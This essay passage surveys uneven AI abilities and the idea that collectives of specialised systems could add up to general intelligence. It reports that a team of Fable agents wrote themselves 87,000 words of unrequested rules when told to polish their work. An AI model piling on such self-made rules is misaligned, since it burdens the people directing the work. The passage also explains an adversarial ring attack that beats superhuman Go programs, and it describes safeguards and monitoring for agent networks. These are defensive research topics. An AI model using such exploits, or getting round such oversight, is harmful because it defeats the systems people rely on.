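| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 65.6% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90.0% |
| Zhu | 96 configurations | 12 | 79.4% |

According to Krakauer, one factor typically explains 40–60% of the variation in people's test scores. For language models, that share is higher.

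Part of the reason is that newer models tend to be better at everything. When Krakauer removed the effect of release date, the factor's share fell from 90% to 77%. Zhu measured the factor's share of only the variation that the benchmarks have in common, and the same adjustment lowered it from 74.5% to 59.6%, though this result is uncertain enough that there may have been no fall. Model size also matters. Kearns (2026) reports in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the number of parameters explained 25% of the variation in the factor in Ilić and Gignac's data.

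A common factor does not show that models have a single underlying ability. Krakauer distinguishes between *g* as a statistical summary of test scores and *g* as a cause of them. Models might improve together because they have similar designs, because they learn from much of the same text, or because every company works on the same popular benchmarks. Ilić and Gignac thought "general achievement" might describe their factor better than "general intelligence".

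A common factor does not show that models are equally good at everything, either. Suppose three models and a typical person had these scores out of 100:

| | Proving theorems | Doing laundry |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 50 | 2 |
| Model 2 | 70 | 4 |
| Model 3 | 90 | 6 |
| Typical person | 10 | 95 |

Among the three models, the two scores are perfectly correlated, so one factor explains 100% of the variation. But every model is far better than the person at theorems and very bad at laundry. Rescaling the scores removes this contrast because it expresses each model's result relative to the other models.

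A single scale is therefore useful for comparing language models with one another, but it provides almost no information about how their abilities compare with a person's. It also covers only what the benchmarks test. For example, Zhu's main analysis used 12 benchmarks and left out the only one that involved images, because too few models had scores on it. Even among models, a single number loses some information. When Zhu predicted scores on tests of professional and multi-step work from the other benchmarks, a simple average explained 77% of the variation and three factors explained 81%.

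### Where models excel in mathematics

Mathematics is one of the areas where general-purpose models most clearly outperform nearly everyone. In August 2026 OpenAI announced solutions to ten major open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. One concerned groups, the structures mathematicians use to describe symmetry. Nobody had known whether any group was non-sofic, meaning that finite objects cannot approximate it in a particular way, and OpenAI's model constructed one.

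Another solution concerned Ramsey numbers. Suppose every two guests at a party are joined by a string in one of $k$ colors. The Ramsey number here is the smallest number of guests that guarantees some three of them are joined by strings of a single color. With two colors, it is six. OpenAI's model proved that the number grows faster than exponentially as colors are added. The mathematician Timothy Gowers had not necessarily expected to see the problem solved in his lifetime.

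Gowers (2026), in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, noticed that almost all of the most famous results by models were counterexamples, which are exceptions that disprove a general claim. He also pointed out that models can prove difficult statements, and that counterexamples are hard to define exactly. For example, Vinogradov's theorem states that every odd number beyond some point is the sum of three primes. Formally, Vinogradov refuted the claim that exceptions go on forever by finding a number beyond which there are none. Nobody would call this a counterexample, because he had to prove something about every larger odd number.

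If models are especially good at finding counterexamples, one possible reason is that the search can try many ideas and needs only one to work, which favors a fast system.

Gowers did not think models were better than all people at every part of mathematics, because models that fast would then have produced a huge number of results. He expected his remarks to become outdated quickly, and they did. AI systems produced many more results that autumn, including proofs of famous statements, so their tendency to find counterexamples rather than proofs may have been temporary.

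### Gaps in taste and judgment

Ethan Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship at the Wharton School, tested Claude Fable 5.2 on a wider range of work before its release. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) defines AGI as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks people do on a computer. This definition leaves out physical work and dealing with people. By that standard, he considers Fable "almost" AGI, or "Jagged AGI".

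Some of Fable's work was expert-level. It turned a small USB keyboard into a game console with six games, although Mollick knew of no public instructions for this. It also planned a business that would tell equipment sellers about upcoming park and water projects, using public agendas from 201 local governments. The plan would have impressed Mollick if a team of his MBA students had produced it. He stopped the experiment before Fable could run the business, so the result is evidence only of planning ability.

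Fable's weaknesses were harder to describe. Mollick asked it for an engaging version of a notoriously difficult literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Fable researched the 35 major works on Auden's list, and Mollick found no major errors in the result. But the first version was a joyless fifteen-week course with tests, and the next was a children's game about ringing bells. Fable also explained the rhythm of a poem confidently without considering what Auden had written about the poem. It fixed each problem within minutes once Mollick pointed it out, but it hadn't noticed any of them itself.

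In another of Mollick's projects, a team of Fable agents built 328 three-dimensional worlds in two days, and he told them to stop making new ones and polish what they had. A few days later, he found that they had set up an internal bureaucracy for the polishing, with 87,000 words of rules, according to 新智元's *沃顿教授一句“打磨”，Claude反手给自己写了8.7万词规章* (2026). Although the agents could complete a complicated task, they could not tell when they had done enough.

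These are one person's impressions of tasks he chose himself, and he didn't compare the results with those of human experts given the same instructions. They are useful mainly because benchmarks rarely test whether a course is enjoyable or a rulebook is too long.

### How to test an unfamiliar mind

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell thinks researchers should test AI with the methods psychologists use on babies and animals, which also may not think like adult humans. She describes six principles for doing this in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, which is based on a 2025 lecture. One is to design control experiments that could reveal a different explanation for a system's success.

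Her example is Clever Hans, a German horse that answered arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. In 1904 an official investigation concluded that his abilities were genuine. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst later showed that Hans failed when the questioner did not know the answer or when he could not see the questioner's face. Hans stopped tapping when he saw tiny changes in people's expressions.

Another principle is to vary questions in ways that should not matter. Martha Lewis and Mitchell gave people and GPT models puzzles such as "if abc changes to abd, what does pqrs change to?" They then repeated the puzzles with a reordered alphabet or one made of other symbols. People did about as well as before, but the models did substantially worse.

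Mitchell also recommends looking at how a system gets its answers. Her group tested people and several models on ConceptARC, a set of colored-grid puzzles simpler than those in ARC-AGI, and asked them to state the rule as well as produce the final grid. When people got the grid right, they stated the intended rule about 90% of the time, compared with about 70% for the models. For the models' other correct grids, the stated rule was wrong or fit the examples without using the concept the puzzle was meant to test.

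These experiments used older models, including GPT-3 and OpenAI's o3, so the numbers do not measure how the models of late 2026 perform. The methods still apply, and they help testers act on Chilson and Schwitzgebel's warning about single results. A tester who finds a strange failure can vary the question to see whether the failure is isolated or the model lacks the ability altogether.

### What training rewards

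Reinforcement learning gives models the most practice at tasks whose results a program can check. A proof checker can score millions of attempted proofs, but no program can reliably judge whether a literature course is enjoyable. Even if a model started equally good at proofs and course design, this kind of training would soon make it much better at proofs.

Data is also uneven. The internet contains enormous amounts of computer code and mathematics, but few records of the forces a hand uses to fold a shirt. People seldom write down what they do without thinking, which may partly explain why Moravec's paradox still holds for some household tasks.

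Even with plenty of data about a task, a model may do poorly on some versions of it. Training favors any rule that gives the right answers on the training examples, and such a rule can fail on cases that a person would consider almost identical to those examples. In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, Mitchell describes a neural network that learned to identify cancer in photographs of skin. The network was more likely to call a mark malignant if the picture included a ruler, because doctors had more often photographed malignant marks next to one.

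A model may also learn an intermediate skill only in part. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) describes an experiment with a two-layer task. The lower layer was adding up numbers on a board. The upper layer was predicting something about the next board that depended on one of those sums and on earlier events. A network that learned to make the predictions gained only a patchy ability to do the sums, which explained some of its failures at prediction. The researchers could trace the cause because they had designed the task. With large language models, researchers rarely know which intermediate steps a task requires or whether the model carries them out.

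### A model that solves hard puzzles and fails easy ones

In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) trained a small language model whose gaps are easy to explain. It solves the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles into order on a four-by-four grid with one empty square. The model is a specialist trained from scratch, with the same kind of design as the models behind ChatGPT.

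1. Bhatia invented a language with 17 symbols, one for each of the 15 tiles, one for the empty square and one to mark the end of a game.
2. Each "sentence" starts with 16 symbols that describe a scrambled board. The rest of the sentence lists which tile to move at each step until the puzzle is solved.
3. A conventional program, the "teacher", solved a million randomly scrambled boards and wrote down its moves.
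4. The model learned to predict the next symbol in these sentences. To play, it receives a new board and writes out the moves.

The model solved 99.9% of 3,000 new random boards. It made the same moves as the teacher on 2,996, solved two in a different way and failed on two. It could not have memorized the answers, because there are more than ten trillion possible boards and it had trained on one million.

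Bhatia then gave the model a board that was one move from finished. It made several wrong moves and lost by trying to move a tile that could not move. It also failed on a board that was already solved, where it only had to write the end symbol. It gave its first wrong moves a probability of over 97%.

This happens because random boards are almost never easy. Only about one in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a training set of a million boards has less than a one-in-three chance of including even one. Every solution passes through a board that is one move from finished, but in the training data that board almost always follows a long series of moves. The model seems to have learned how the teacher's solutions continue rather than a general rule for what to do with any board.

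Neither training nor ordinary testing would reveal the problem. The model's overall accuracy is

$$a = (1-p)\,a_{\text{common}} + p\,a_{\text{rare}}$$

- $a_{\text{common}}$ is its accuracy on ordinary boards.
- $a_{\text{rare}}$ is its accuracy on boards within 20 moves of the solution.
- $p$ is the share of random boards that are this easy, about one in three million.

Easy boards are so rare that failing all of them instead of solving them all would lower overall accuracy by only 0.00003 percentage points. Training reduces average error, so it does almost nothing to correct this weakness. A test on 3,000 random boards would probably miss it too, because the test has only about a one-in-a-thousand chance of including an easy board.

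People usually learn the easy cases first, so they expect anyone who can do the hard ones to do the easy ones too, but that assumption fails here. Adding easy boards to the training data would probably close this gap, but someone would first have to think to test for it.

Large language models have far broader training than Bhatia's, and reinforcement learning lets them learn from their own attempts as well as from a teacher's. They can still have the same kind of weakness where their training data is thin. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) describes the difficulty this creates for users, who may know how accurate a model is on average but need to know whether it will answer a particular question correctly. A small change in wording can turn a correct answer into a confident mistake.

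Mitchell argues in the Yale Review essay that jaggedness comes from intrinsic limits of language models, not just gaps in the data, because the models learn mainly by predicting text and do not explore the world, have bodies or care about results. She quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who said in 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and called this very fundamental. They may be right that people need far fewer examples to learn a rule that carries over to new cases. But we cannot predict from this which weaknesses will last, because developers can often fix one with more data even if the model still generalizes badly.

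### How a weak player beat superhuman Go programs

The Go program KataGo learned a single game with exact rules by playing enormous numbers of games against itself, so it had none of the disadvantages of learning from human text. It became far stronger than any person, but in 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues found a way to beat it, which they described in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*.

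Researchers trained a program solely to defeat the Go program KataGo, whose parameters stayed fixed throughout. The attacking program could use KataGo's own network to predict its replies. It was rewarded only for winning, so it learned to reach positions that KataGo handled badly. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although human amateurs could easily beat the attacking program.

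The most important attack exploited groups of stones that form a ring. In Go, a player captures stones by surrounding them completely. The attacker let KataGo surround a small group, then gradually surrounded KataGo's ring from the outside. KataGo treated the ring as safe until it was too late to save it. The attack also worked against other leading Go programs, and people could learn it. Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team and a strong amateur player, used it to win 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program without computer help during play.

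In 2024 some of the same researchers tested three defenses in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* KataGo's developers had added examples of the attack to its training, but a newly trained attacker still won 91% of games. The researchers then trained a Go program through nine rounds of attack and defense, and a new attacker beat it in 81% of games. They also built a program with a different type of neural network, which lost 78% of its games to a new attacker. The defenses often stopped the attacks they were designed for, but most of the successful new attacks were variations on the same ring.

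The likely cause resembles the one in the 15 puzzle. A program that practices against itself rarely meets these rings, because neither side has a reason to build them. Even a narrow system with perfect scoring and unlimited practice can therefore have a serious weakness. KataGo remained superhuman against ordinary opponents, but a person who set out to exploit this weakness could reliably beat it.

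### Are the gaps closing or moving?

Developers have quickly fixed many known weaknesses. During 2026, models went from near-total failure on ARC-AGI-3 to high scores, and GPT-6.2 Astra spread out a T-shirt after earlier models had failed every time.

Mollick's descriptions of "jagged" AI show how the remaining gaps have changed. In April 2025 he called OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 "Jagged AGI", in a post that Willison (2025) quotes. Those models were unreliable enough that people often needed expertise to work out where to trust AI. In November 2026 he wrote that Fable's jaggedness no longer consisted of simple errors or made-up facts. Two months earlier, Bhatia had written that AI models still made basic blunders, so simple errors have probably become rarer but not disappeared.

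People also find new weaknesses as models become able to take on longer and less well-defined projects, because earlier models never got far enough to show them. For example, if no team of agents in 2025 could work unsupervised for long enough to write 87,000 words of rules for itself, nobody could have discovered then that a team would do so.

Some statistical evidence suggests that models are becoming more different from one another. On four benchmarks, Krakauer found that a single factor explained 92% of the variation among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among those released in the next six months, and 64% among later models. But the last group contained only four models, and scores on some of these benchmarks were close to the maximum by then, which leaves little variation to analyze. Zhu's much larger sample from 2026 still has one dominant factor.

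Gaps should close fastest where people can describe the failure and automatically score attempts to fix it. The Go results suggest that fixing known examples of a failure may not fix the whole class. Taste and judgment are harder still to improve, because training them requires a score that matches the opinions of good human judges. After his trouble with the Auden course, Mollick could not always tell whether Fable had shown poor taste or he had failed to explain what he wanted.

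## Could many specialised systems add up to general intelligence?

A gap in one system's abilities matters less if another system can fill it. OpenAI's models relied on specialist models to finish their protein designs, and people divide work in the same way. An aircraft manufacturer can build an airliner that none of its employees could build alone. If a group of AI systems could together do everything a person can, machines might reach general intelligence even if no single system ever did.

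### Comprehensive AI Services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, then at the University of Oxford, developed this idea into a model called Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS). He was arguing against the common assumption that very advanced AI would be a single agent with its own goals. His argument has three steps.

1. The basic unit is an AI service, which delivers a bounded result for a bounded task with bounded resources. A translation service receives a text, returns a translation and stops. Knowing more chemistry or history would improve its translations, so it could know far more than any person and still do nothing but translate.
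2. AI development also consists of tasks, such as designing networks, building benchmarks and testing products. People do these tasks now, so if AI can gradually automate human tasks, it can automate these too. None of them requires a system that can do everything. AI could therefore speed up its own progress, as I. J. Good expected, without any machine redesigning itself.
3. Once services can develop other services, the whole collection can acquire new abilities on request. Drexler considers this equivalent to general intelligence. He locates it in "a pool of functionality" and not in any one agent.

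Drexler pictures the possible tasks as a floor and the services as tiles that cover it. To find the right service for a task, software could describe every task and service with a list of numbers, giving similar items similar numbers, and then search for the closest match. The online retailer Alibaba already matches customers with products this way, among billions of items. If no existing service covers a task, a development service trains a new system for it, which takes longer and costs more.

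Drexler's report appeared a month before OpenAI's GPT-2, and large language models soon changed how developers build AI. In 2023 one critic objected that the report seemed to assume a separate model for each task, which is wasteful when training is expensive. Suppose a model for a single task costs \$1 trillion to train, while a general-purpose model costs \$999 billion to train and \$1 billion to adapt to each task. The first task costs \$1 trillion either way, but a hundred tasks cost \$100 trillion with separate models and about \$1.1 trillion with the shared one. Many tasks would then be automated at around the same time, instead of automation spreading slowly from task to task. A few companies would supply the shared models, and a fault in one model could affect every service built on it.

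Drexler accepted part of this criticism the same year. He had expected specialized systems to provide specialized services, but language models showed that one general technology could provide many services. They also weakened his argument that a single general system would be too complicated to build. He still thought the services model fit reality well, because companies adapt general-purpose models to particular jobs. The critic also expected some specialization, since a small translation model is cheaper to run than one that could manage a company.

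This update keeps the services model viable but weakens it as an alternative to AGI. If most services are adaptations of one general-purpose model, much of the collection's breadth comes from that model, so the collection's success would not show that narrow systems can add up to a general one.

### Patchwork AGI

A more recent version starts from the AI agents that companies already use. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, define AGI as a system that can perform any task people routinely perform. They suggest that it may first appear as a patchwork AGI, a group of systems that can together perform all these tasks although no single member can.

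Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a group of agents producing a financial report. One agent plans the work and delegates it. A second searches for news and company filings, a third extracts figures such as revenue, and a fourth writes code to analyze the trends. The first agent then combines the results. Tomašev and colleagues expect such arrangements to spread because the most capable models cost too much for most tasks. Shared standards such as the Model Context Protocol, which connects models to tools and data, make agents easier to combine.

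A patchwork AGI could form gradually as the network of agents gains skills, or suddenly when someone introduces a better orchestrator, the agent that assigns the work. It might not need an orchestrator if agents could find and buy one another's services. If businesses had to pay a lot to connect agents to their work, the network would stay sparse and progress would be slower.

General intelligence could emerge from a network of specialised systems without anyone noticing, because a network has no release date and no single model to test. Tomašev and colleagues propose watching for groups that routinely solve problems none of their members can solve alone, across a wide range of subjects. Another sign would be a stable cluster of agents that exchange unusually large amounts of information.

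They propose four layers of safeguards:

- The market in which agents trade services would have controlled connections to the outside world and automatic brakes on sudden surges of activity. Agents would have identities tied to legal owners, and might have to put down a deposit that they lose if they cause harm.
- Each agent would have to meet minimum standards before joining, including a reliable way to shut it down.
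- Trained overseers and monitoring software would look for unexpected group behavior.
- Laws would settle who is liable when many agents contribute to one result, with support from insurance and international standards.

Several layers of protection are better than one only if they do not all fail for the same reason. Safety also conflicts with usefulness, because the market is valuable for its effects on the outside world, and every connection that allows those effects can also let harm out. Requiring human approval for important actions would help, but a large network could produce more such actions than people could check.

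People might also be part of the patchwork. If agents set the goals and hired people only for narrow or physical jobs, Tomašev and colleagues would still call the result patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense. They acknowledge that including people risks making the idea trivial, since a group with enough capable people can already do what people do.

### Societies of domain-specific models

Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026), in *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, want developers to build such a collective deliberately, from small models that are each superhuman in one field. They think this would use far less energy than increasingly large general models. They also think language models reason deeply only in fields with explicit formal structures, such as mathematics and coding, so other fields need structures of their own.

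The method starts with reliable texts about a field. Software extracts a knowledge graph from them, a network of facts such as which drug treats which disease. Following a chain of links through the graph produces a practice question and the reasoning that answers it. A small language model trains on these questions.

This worked well in medicine. Researchers trained a model with 32 billion parameters on more than 24,000 such questions, and it beat larger general-purpose models on a test of 3,675 questions from 15 medical areas. Another model, less than half that size, was trained only on chains of up to three links but could also answer questions that needed four or five. It beat GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on the hardest questions, though both are well behind the best models of late 2026.

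Belova and colleagues propose combining specialist models through an orchestrator that divides each request among them. For a patient with diabetic kidney disease, it might use models for diabetes, kidneys, the heart and drugs. The drug model would have to run after the kidney model, because kidney function affects which drugs are safe. The models could query one another, and a final stage would check the answer against clinical guidelines. Without this coordination, the models might use inconsistent assumptions, repeat one another's work or leave contradictions unresolved.

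Belova and colleagues expect the society to approach the breadth of AGI as developers add specialists, until nobody needs a single general model. But their best evidence is about individual specialists, and medicine is a favorable field because it has good textbooks and many well-established facts. A knowledge graph would help less in designing an enjoyable literature course. The society is also not purely narrow, since the medical specialists began as language models and the paper describes the orchestrator as "general-purpose".

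### An archipelago of experts

Some researchers would not call such a collection intelligent even if it could do everything a person does. David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell argued in 2025 that intelligence means doing "more with less" by using a few general ideas to solve many problems. Their main example is the inverse square law. Doubling the distance from a source reduces its effect to a quarter, whether that effect is gravity, electric force or sound. They contrast this kind of understanding with "vast assemblages of diverse calculators", which gain abilities only by adding parts.

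In *Emergence is Overrated*, Kilov (2026) replies that this standard would exclude most human thought. In a 1980 experiment, people had to work out how to destroy a tumor with radiation without harming the tissue around it. The answer is to aim several weak rays at the tumor from different directions. Some participants had just read a story about a general who captured a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along different roads. When the story was part of a memory task, only three of 15 people found the solution. In another version, researchers told people to use the story as a hint, and 76% solved the problem at least partly.

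Experts also have trouble transferring what they know. Surgeons' years of experience did not predict how well they did on a surgical simulator, and neurologists diagnosed heart cases poorly. When researchers changed the rules of bridge, better players found it harder to adapt than weaker ones did. Kilov concludes that expertise is mostly a large stock of separate patterns. If people count as intelligent anyway, then an AI system made of millions of specialized modules with no unifying principles, an "archipelago of experts", should count as intelligent too.

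This evidence shows that expert skills are narrow, but people have more than expert skills. A neurologist who cannot diagnose a heart condition can still recognize that the patient needs a cardiologist, and could retrain as one. Kilov accepts that people sometimes transfer deep ideas between fields. In the tumor experiment, most people could use the right idea once someone had told them where to look, which suggests that an archipelago would need something to direct its modules in the same way.

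The disagreement is partly about how to define general intelligence. If each specialised system needed its own large training set, the collection would do badly on François Chollet's measure, which rewards learning from little experience, but it could still meet OpenAI's definition, which is based on performance at economically valuable work.

### Who divides the work, and what if no specialist fits?

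Dividing a problem well among specialists requires knowing what kinds of expertise the problem needs and which of its parts depend on others. If only a general intelligence can do that, the collective already contains one and the specialists are its tools. Drexler argues that coordination overlaps little with specialist knowledge, so a system that coordinates a chemical plant would not need to master organic chemistry. Human managers also coordinate specialists without mastering their fields, but they have general intelligence, so their example does not show that a narrow coordinator would be enough.

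How work is divided among copies of a model seems to matter a lot. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) describes tests by Jwalapuram and colleagues of six programs that divide the work automatically. Asking one model the same question several times and taking the most common answer beat them almost everywhere, often at less than a tenth of the cost. But when human experts who understood the task designed the division for one with a lot of material to keep track of, GPT-5's score rose from 57.0 to 96.5.

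Gaps between specialists are a bigger problem for long projects than for single questions. If specialists cover 95% of subtasks, and a project has 20 unrelated subtasks, the chance that they cover all of them is 36%. Drexler proposes training a new specialist whenever a gap appears. This should work if the task has plenty of examples or if a program can score the results. A rare task with no clear measure of success meets neither condition, but a general-purpose model can at least attempt it from a description.

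The collective also has to detect when none of its specialists was trained for a problem. An orchestrator that always picks the closest match will send the problem to one of them anyway, and that specialist may give a confident wrong answer, as Bhatia's puzzle model did when it received an unusually easy board.

### How errors build up

Small errors add up in a chain of systems, as Goldfeder and colleagues worry they do in a single language model. If 100 steps must all succeed and each is 99% reliable, the chain succeeds about 37% of the time.

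Checking can greatly improve this. The table compares several arrangements, assuming that each attempt at a step has a 1% chance of failing.

| Arrangement | Failures per step | Chance of completing 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| No checking | 1% | 37% |
| A checker finds and fixes nine in ten errors | 0.1% | 90% |
| Majority vote of three independent attempts | 0.03% | 97% |
| Majority vote, but half of each system's errors are shared by all three | 0.5% | 60% |

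Voting is much less effective when the voters make the same mistakes, as copies of one model are likely to do. Separately trained specialists might share fewer errors, but often only one of them would be competent to vote on a given question.

With enough checking, very long chains of agents are possible. Anchan and Sen report that Meyerson and colleagues completed a million-step version of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, without error. Meyerson's team gave each step to a fresh agent and used voting to choose the move. The puzzle has exact rules and divides naturally into small steps, so the result does not show that a chain of agents could run a hospital equally reliably.

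Dividing a long task has another advantage, because language models become less accurate as they accumulate material to keep track of. The disadvantage is that every handoff can lose information. Anchan and Sen illustrate this with an agent that checks a list of financial transactions. It fails on about 1% of transactions when it starts, but on 19% by the hundredth. Each handoff to a fresh agent adds about a 2% risk of failure. These invented but plausible numbers give the following results for 100 transactions:

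| Division of work | Chance of no mistakes |
|---|---|
| One agent does all 100 | 0.002% |
| 100 agents do one each | 5% |
| 20 agents do five each | 16% |

A moderate division works best here. For a very short list, one agent would do better because it would need no handoffs.

Anchan and Sen also tested a real model on a similar task. They measured how quickly its accuracy fell and how much each handoff reduced it, and calculated that dividing the work should be better for lists longer than about ten steps. It was better at 20, 50 and 100 steps, and the success rates were within nine percentage points of their predictions. They did not test shorter lists, so the point at which a team overtakes a single agent is still a prediction.

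### Tests of teams against single agents

Teams of agents often look good in tests because they use more computing power than the single agent they are compared with. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave teams and single agents the same number of tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) for reasoning. On questions that required combining several facts, single agents did as well as teams or better. The mathematical reason is that a summary passed between agents cannot contain more information about the problem than the original material. A team can still do better if a single agent makes poor use of that material, as in Anchan and Sen's experiment.

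Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, ran a broader comparison. They tested 260 combinations of models, tasks and team designs, with the same tools and computing budget for each. The results depended heavily on the task:

| Task | Team design | Change from a single agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | Central coordinator | +80.8% |
| Web browsing | Agents communicate directly | +9.2% |
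| Planning in a game | All designs tested | −39% to −70% |

Financial analysis divides into parts that agents can do at the same time, but each step in the planning game depends on earlier ones, so dividing the work broke up the reasoning. Teams of agents that worked separately multiplied errors by 17.2, compared with 4.4 for teams with a central coordinator that checked the agents' work. Adding agents tended to reduce performance when a single agent already scored above 45%. If this pattern holds for newer models, teams will help less with tasks that single models have become good at, though they may still help with harder ones.

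Larger teams also need more coordination. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that teams building web applications used the fewest tokens per agent with about eight agents. With more agents, the effort of coordinating began to outweigh the benefits. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) compares these difficulties with those of computer networks, where machines hold conflicting versions of the same information or wait for the slowest one to finish.

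All of these experiments used language models as team members, so they tested ways of dividing work among generalists. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) points out that specialization in today's AI teams is often superficial. Two "specialists" may be the same model with different instructions, and the benefit often comes from working in parallel. Truly narrow systems would have more to gain from a team, since none of them could do the whole task alone, but they would also be worse at noticing one another's mistakes. The results therefore do not show how well a collective of narrow systems would work.

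### Would a general collective refute "unattainable"?

A network of programs is still a machine, so a network with general intelligence would refute the claim that no machine could have it. Replying that the ability belonged to the group would not help Landgrebe and Smith, because their argument covers all software, however engineers arrange it. The boundary of a system is also partly a matter of convention, since a mixture-of-experts model has many parts but counts as one system.

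If specialised systems together amounted to general intelligence, it could still be true that no single trained model will ever be general. But that narrower claim would matter much less, because a company that could replace an entire department with software would have little reason to care how many models the software contained. For those who consider AGI ill-defined, defining it for a collective would also require choosing which systems and people to count as part of it.

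A refutation would require the collective to work without people in the roles that need general intelligence. If engineers design every division of work and experts step in whenever no specialist fits, the collective still depends on their general intelligence. If a general-purpose model fills those roles well enough for any task, that model may already be the AGI that was supposed to be unattainable. The clearest test would be to give a collective with a narrow coordinator and narrow specialists a task that none of its designers had planned for, but neither Kim and colleagues nor Anchan and Sen built such a collective.

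## Can AI be powerful without being general?

A system's power is the size of the effect it can have on the world, and its generality is the range of tasks it can do. A program that could only break codes might have a much larger effect than an adequate all-round assistant. Whether a system with large gaps can be powerful depends mostly on how the tasks it does well combine with the ones it does badly. In most production, one weakness limits the whole because a product needs all of its parts, but one decisive advantage is enough to win many contests.

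### When every task is needed

Suppose a product requires two equally important tasks, one done by AI and one by people, and that output is the harmonic mean of the two:

$$Y = \frac{2}{\frac{1}{A} + \frac{1}{B}}$$

- $Y$ is the output.
- $A$ is how much of its task the AI can do.
- $B$ is how much of their task people can do.

The average speed of a round trip follows the same formula. A cyclist who rides to the next town and back at 10 km/h averages 10 km/h. If the ride home took no time, the average would be 20 km/h, because the ride out would take just as long. Similarly, if $A$ and $B$ are both 10, output is 10. If AI makes $A$ unlimited, $1/A$ falls to zero, but output only doubles to 20 because the other half of the work is no faster.

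The table compares this with other ways of combining the tasks. People's task stays at 10 throughout.

| Rule | A = 10 | A = 20 | A = 100 | A unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Harmonic mean | 10 | 13.3 | 18.2 | 20 |
| Arithmetic mean | 10 | 15 | 55 | Unlimited |
| Maximum | 10 | 20 | 100 | Unlimited |

In the first two rows, people's work is a bottleneck that limits the output of the whole process, however well the AI does its part. With the harmonic mean, a tenfold improvement in the AI already brings 82% of the possible gain, so improving it further at the same task adds little. Output rises much more when AI takes over more tasks. If all tasks are equally important, AI with unlimited productivity at nine tasks out of ten multiplies output by ten, and at 99 out of 100 it multiplies output by a hundred.

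### Weak links in the economy

Two Stanford economists, Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply this reasoning to the whole US economy. They call the limiting tasks "weak links". If AI did some tasks without limit and nothing else changed, output would be multiplied by

$$\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{1-\sigma}}$$

- $s$ is the share of the economy's spending that currently goes to those tasks.
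- $\sigma$ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Below 1, every task is essential. The harmonic mean is the case where $\sigma$ is 0.5.

| Tasks that AI does without limit | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of spending) | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| Half of all paid work (33%) | 1.2 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
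| Almost everything (95%) | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

If $\sigma$ is 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer, unlimited free software would make the economy only about 1% larger. But the results depend heavily on $\sigma$, especially when AI can do nearly everything. The most comparable estimate they cite, which measures how easily machines and workers replace each other, is 0.4 to 0.5. The calculation also assumes that nobody reorganizes work to take advantage of the unlimited software.

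Their evidence from history is about narrow machines, such as the combine harvesters that replaced farm workers who used hand tools. They estimate how much US productivity would have grown if machines had taken over no new tasks after 1950 but had kept getting better at the old ones. At least 87% of the growth up to 2023 would not have happened. The figure is rough because they asked ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over by each year, and it falls to 57% with a $\sigma$ of 0.1. Even at the lower figure, most of the gain seems to have come from giving machines more kinds of work. This required machines as a group to cover a wider range of tasks, though no single machine had to be general.

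Jones and Tonetti also simulate the future. If machines keep improving at their usual rate, incomes in 2060 are only 13% higher than they would be with constant growth. If all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry have, economic growth approaches 10% a year by 2040. In this second simulation, incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite income is impossible, so the model stops being useful at that point.

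*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) traces much of the disagreement between economists and AI developers to the assumption about weak links. The expected timing of automation also matters. The blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040 because its author expects automation sooner than Jones and Tonetti do.

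### Jagged tools in ordinary jobs

The same problem exists within a single job. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) studies work in which output depends on the quality of each task multiplied together. The name comes from the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, even though almost every other part worked.

Suppose a legal case requires reviewing documents, understanding the client and planning a strategy. A lawyer does each of these well 80% of the time, and the case succeeds only if all three go well:

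$$0.8 \times 0.8 \times 0.8 \approx 51\%$$

Software then takes over the documents and handles them no better than the lawyer did. If the extra time lets the lawyer do each of the other two tasks well 90% of the time, the success rate rises to 65%. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism. Perfect software would raise the rate to 81%, after which only the lawyer could improve it. But software that did its task well only half the time would lower the rate to about 41%.

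A narrow tool can therefore make a person more effective without being superhuman, if it is good enough at its task. It is less clear whether this is good for workers. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans discusses a remark by Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, that if AI automates 90% of a job, everyone will do the other 10%. In law, for example, this could make each lawyer more valuable, or it could reduce the number of lawyers needed for the same work.

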